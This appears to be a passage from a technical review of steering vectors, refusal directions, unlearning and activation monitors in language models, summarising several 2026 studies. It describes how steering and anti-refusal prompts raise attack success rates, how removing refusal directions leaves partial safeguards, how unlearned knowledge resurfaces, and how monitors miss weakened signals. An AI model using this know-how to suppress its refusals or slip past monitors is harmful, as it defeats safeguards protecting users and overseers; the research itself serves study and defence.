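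The cosine similarities provide less support than they seem to, because almost all the directions subtract the same harmless average. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for harmless prompts were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions would meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even if the two kinds had nothing special in common. The steering results also come from strengths at which the models refused almost everything, which hides smaller differences. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B, which left both refusal rates at about half.

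A shared component can't explain the cones, because their basis directions are perpendicular. Later layers may instead turn different changes in the activations into the same refusal.

### Why successful steering does not identify a concept

If several vectors produce the same behaviour, success with one of them doesn't show that it is the model's representation of a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call this problem non-identifiability. Their main argument has three steps:

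1. For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by about αJv. Here α is the strength of the steering, and the matrix J describes how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation.
2. Suppose there is a vector v₀ that has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0.
3. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of v₀ would also work, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

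For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, the vectors (1, 0), (1, 5) and (1, −20) all steer the model identically. We can't tell from the output alone which of them represents politeness.

The argument depends on step 2, but the vector it requires may not exist. J has about 50,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and about 4,000 columns, so every direction could have an effect. J also changes with the prompt, and v₀ would have to be irrelevant for all prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that real outputs vary in relatively few ways, which would leave many directions with little effect, but they did not measure J.

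*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* tests vectors that steer Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B towards formality, politeness and humour. Adding a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector made a negligible difference to the resulting text. According to the conference abstract, the perturbed vectors were 95 to 100 per cent as effective as the originals.

This figure is weaker evidence than it appears. In the full paper, the random perpendicular vectors had efficacies of 96 to 102 per cent when used without the original steering vector. According to the argument, a vector that makes no difference when added to the steering vector should do nothing by itself. More likely, the scores, which rely on word lists and features such as sentence length, hardly responded to the steering.

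*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares two directions that make a model decline questions it would otherwise answer wrongly, one from a linear probe and the other from a single sparse-autoencoder feature. Their effects on behaviour were indistinguishable, but only the probe direction moved the activations towards those of ordinary refusals.

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four assumptions, any one of which could make a steering vector unique apart from its length:

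- **Independence.** The activations are a linear mixture of traits that vary independently and don't follow a normal distribution.
- **Sparsity.** The true vector has only a few non-zero entries, and the researcher observes enough of its effects. In the example above, this would favour (1, 0).
- **Several environments.** The researcher observes the same trait in settings where accidental correlations change but the trait's own effect doesn't.
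- **Consistency across layers.** A known relationship links the vector at one layer to the vector at the next.

They did not test whether these assumptions hold in language models. The third assumption suggests a practical check, which is to compute a vector from each of several unrelated sets of prompts and keep only what the vectors have in common.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026), Shukla tested whether steering vectors match separately identified sparse-autoencoder features, using 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. If a steering vector represents its concept, the matching feature should be prominent in it. But that feature was among the vector's top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, no better than chance. Vectors trained to change the output had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly perpendicular to the matching features.

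The test assumes that the autoencoder has found the right feature for each concept. But an autoencoder can split one concept among several features, in which case a good steering vector might not closely match any of them. This may be why Joad and colleagues got a different result for refusal. They combined many features, chosen for their activity during refusals, and the combinations had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the refusal directions.

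### Side effects of steering on safety

Steering one trait can change how a model handles harmful requests. In March 2026, Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models towards traits such as openness and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They measured the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe response.

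Steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points on unmodified requests. When combined with simple prompts designed to discourage refusal, steering raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait and the model. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the rate. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems lowered it, which would be hard to predict from the trait's name.

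The angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction was a better predictor. In five of the six models, it accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of the variation in how much different vectors changed the attack success rate, but it explained almost none in the smallest model, Qwen 3B. Vectors that pointed towards refusal made attacks less successful, but one of them also greatly increased refusals of harmless requests.

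Removing this overlap from the steering vectors is not enough to make them safe. When Li and colleagues projected out the refusal direction, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11 to 25 per cent. They suggest that the vectors still overlapped with other refusal directions, or that later layers recreated the deleted component. The overlap is still useful for predicting which vectors are risky.

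*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) also found that steering a model towards a compliant persona indirectly reduced refusals. The persona and refusal directions had cosine similarities of only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, which is more overlap than random directions would have but too little for direct cancellation to explain the effect. Checking for overlap at one layer can therefore miss side effects that arise later in the network.

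### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning is the closest equivalent of concept erasure in language models. It retrains a model to lose particular knowledge and keep the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the lost knowledge often returns after a little further training.

They tested for hidden knowledge by making Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of facts, retraining it on 80 per cent of them, and asking about the other 20 per cent. They chose the two groups so that one would reveal as little as possible about the other. If the retrained model can answer questions about the second group, the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

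To see what had changed inside the model, they found the main directions along which its activations varied. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, meaning the few directions with the most variation. Retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change along these directions, but much less of the change along the minor components. A simplified model of training gives a reason:

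share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along a component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. When retraining has recovered 95 per cent of the change along one component, it has recovered only about 3 per cent along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues therefore developed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. This directs more of the change towards the minor components. They added MCU to an existing method, MLP Breaking, with and without CIR, a technique that removes dominant components from the training updates instead. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. Before unlearning, the model scored 68.4 per cent on the dates of historical events and 57.6 per cent on cybersecurity.

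| Method | Dates: after unlearning | Dates: after retraining | Cybersecurity: after unlearning | Cybersecurity: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| With MCU | 29.0 | 49.5 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| With CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| With both | 25.9 | 30.9 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MCU alone helped only a little, while CIR helped much more. Combining them kept the scores after retraining closest to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. The combination lowered the model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, only slightly, from 65.1 per cent to 63.8 after it unlearned dates and to 64.7 after it unlearned cybersecurity.

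In a further test on cybersecurity, the team varied which 32 directions they removed before calculating the loss. Accuracy after retraining was 31.6 per cent when they removed the dominant directions, 36.9 per cent for less prominent ones and 37.6 per cent for random ones. This supports their explanation, but the method was sensitive to its settings. On biology questions, removing only two dominant directions gave 36.7 per cent after retraining, worse than the 29.7 per cent without MCU.

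### How far the comparison with image models goes

Language models share three of the problems that researchers found in image models. Several directions can produce the same behaviour, just as several learned embeddings can make an edited Stable Diffusion model draw a church. Directions for different traits overlap, so editing one affects others. A model can also retain knowledge that doesn't show in its outputs. Xiao and colleagues' retraining test checks for this, much as other tests do by having an edited image model finish a half-drawn object.

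The vectors are in different places in image models and language models. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, projecting the prompt embedding once affects every cross-attention layer. In a language model, a later layer can restore what an edit removed from an earlier one. This could also happen in newer image models with joint attention. Engineers can monitor or edit a language model at many layers, but they also have more layers to check.

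A language model also generates its output one token at a time, with each token depending on the earlier ones, so a small change at the start of a reply can affect everything after it. An image model works on the whole picture at every step. Refusal is also a way of responding, whereas a church or a painter's style is something the model depicts. A deletion that misses some routes therefore has opposite effects on safety in the two cases. It leaves an unwanted concept available in an image model, but it leaves part of the safeguard in place when someone tries to disable refusal in a language model.

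Researchers can also put both kinds of model into states that ordinary prompts may never produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) presents evidence that no prompt gives a language model exactly the activations that steering produces. The evidence comes from practical searches, since nobody can try every prompt. Steered activations thus resemble the learned image embeddings that match no word. Steering can reveal what a model is capable of, but it may overstate what someone could make it do with a prompt.

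### Directions as monitors and partial controls

A direction can be useful for monitoring even if deleting it would not remove the concept, because a monitor only has to read the activations. A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, while the model needs roughly 8 billion. Finding suitable directions can also take little compute. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) identified refusal subspaces within seconds, including in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

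The activations may also show that a request is harmful when the reply does not. *Minionese* (2026) describes work from 2025 that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. When an adversarial prompt suppressed the refusal, the activations could still mark the request as harmful. A monitor that reads the harm direction could therefore catch some requests that the model fails to refuse. It would not catch all of them, because changes to a prompt can also weaken the signal a monitor measures, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for one of their refusal directions.

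Steering is less dependable than monitoring because it has to change the output in the right way each time. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute a steering vector. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely across inputs and was often the opposite of the intended one. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) attributes this to other concepts that overlap with the target and differ from one input to the next. In tests with 100 concepts, steering more strongly in directions perpendicular to the main one made the target concept appear sooner, but also made the text break down sooner.

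Partial control is still useful when an occasional failure does little harm, as with tone or needless refusals. *EmoRSS* (2026), for example, aims to reduce needless refusals by using a refusal subspace to estimate how far emotional language pushes a model towards refusing a harmless request.

For more serious harms, a probe is better suited to selecting requests for a closer check than to blocking them. Suppose a monitor matched Park and colleagues' probe for unsafe terms, catching 94.5 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flagging 3.4 per cent of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, out of a million requests the monitor would catch 945 harmful ones and miss 55. It would also flag about 34,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 3 per cent of its warnings would be correct. A slower and more accurate classifier could then examine the flagged requests, about 3.5 per cent of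 the total.
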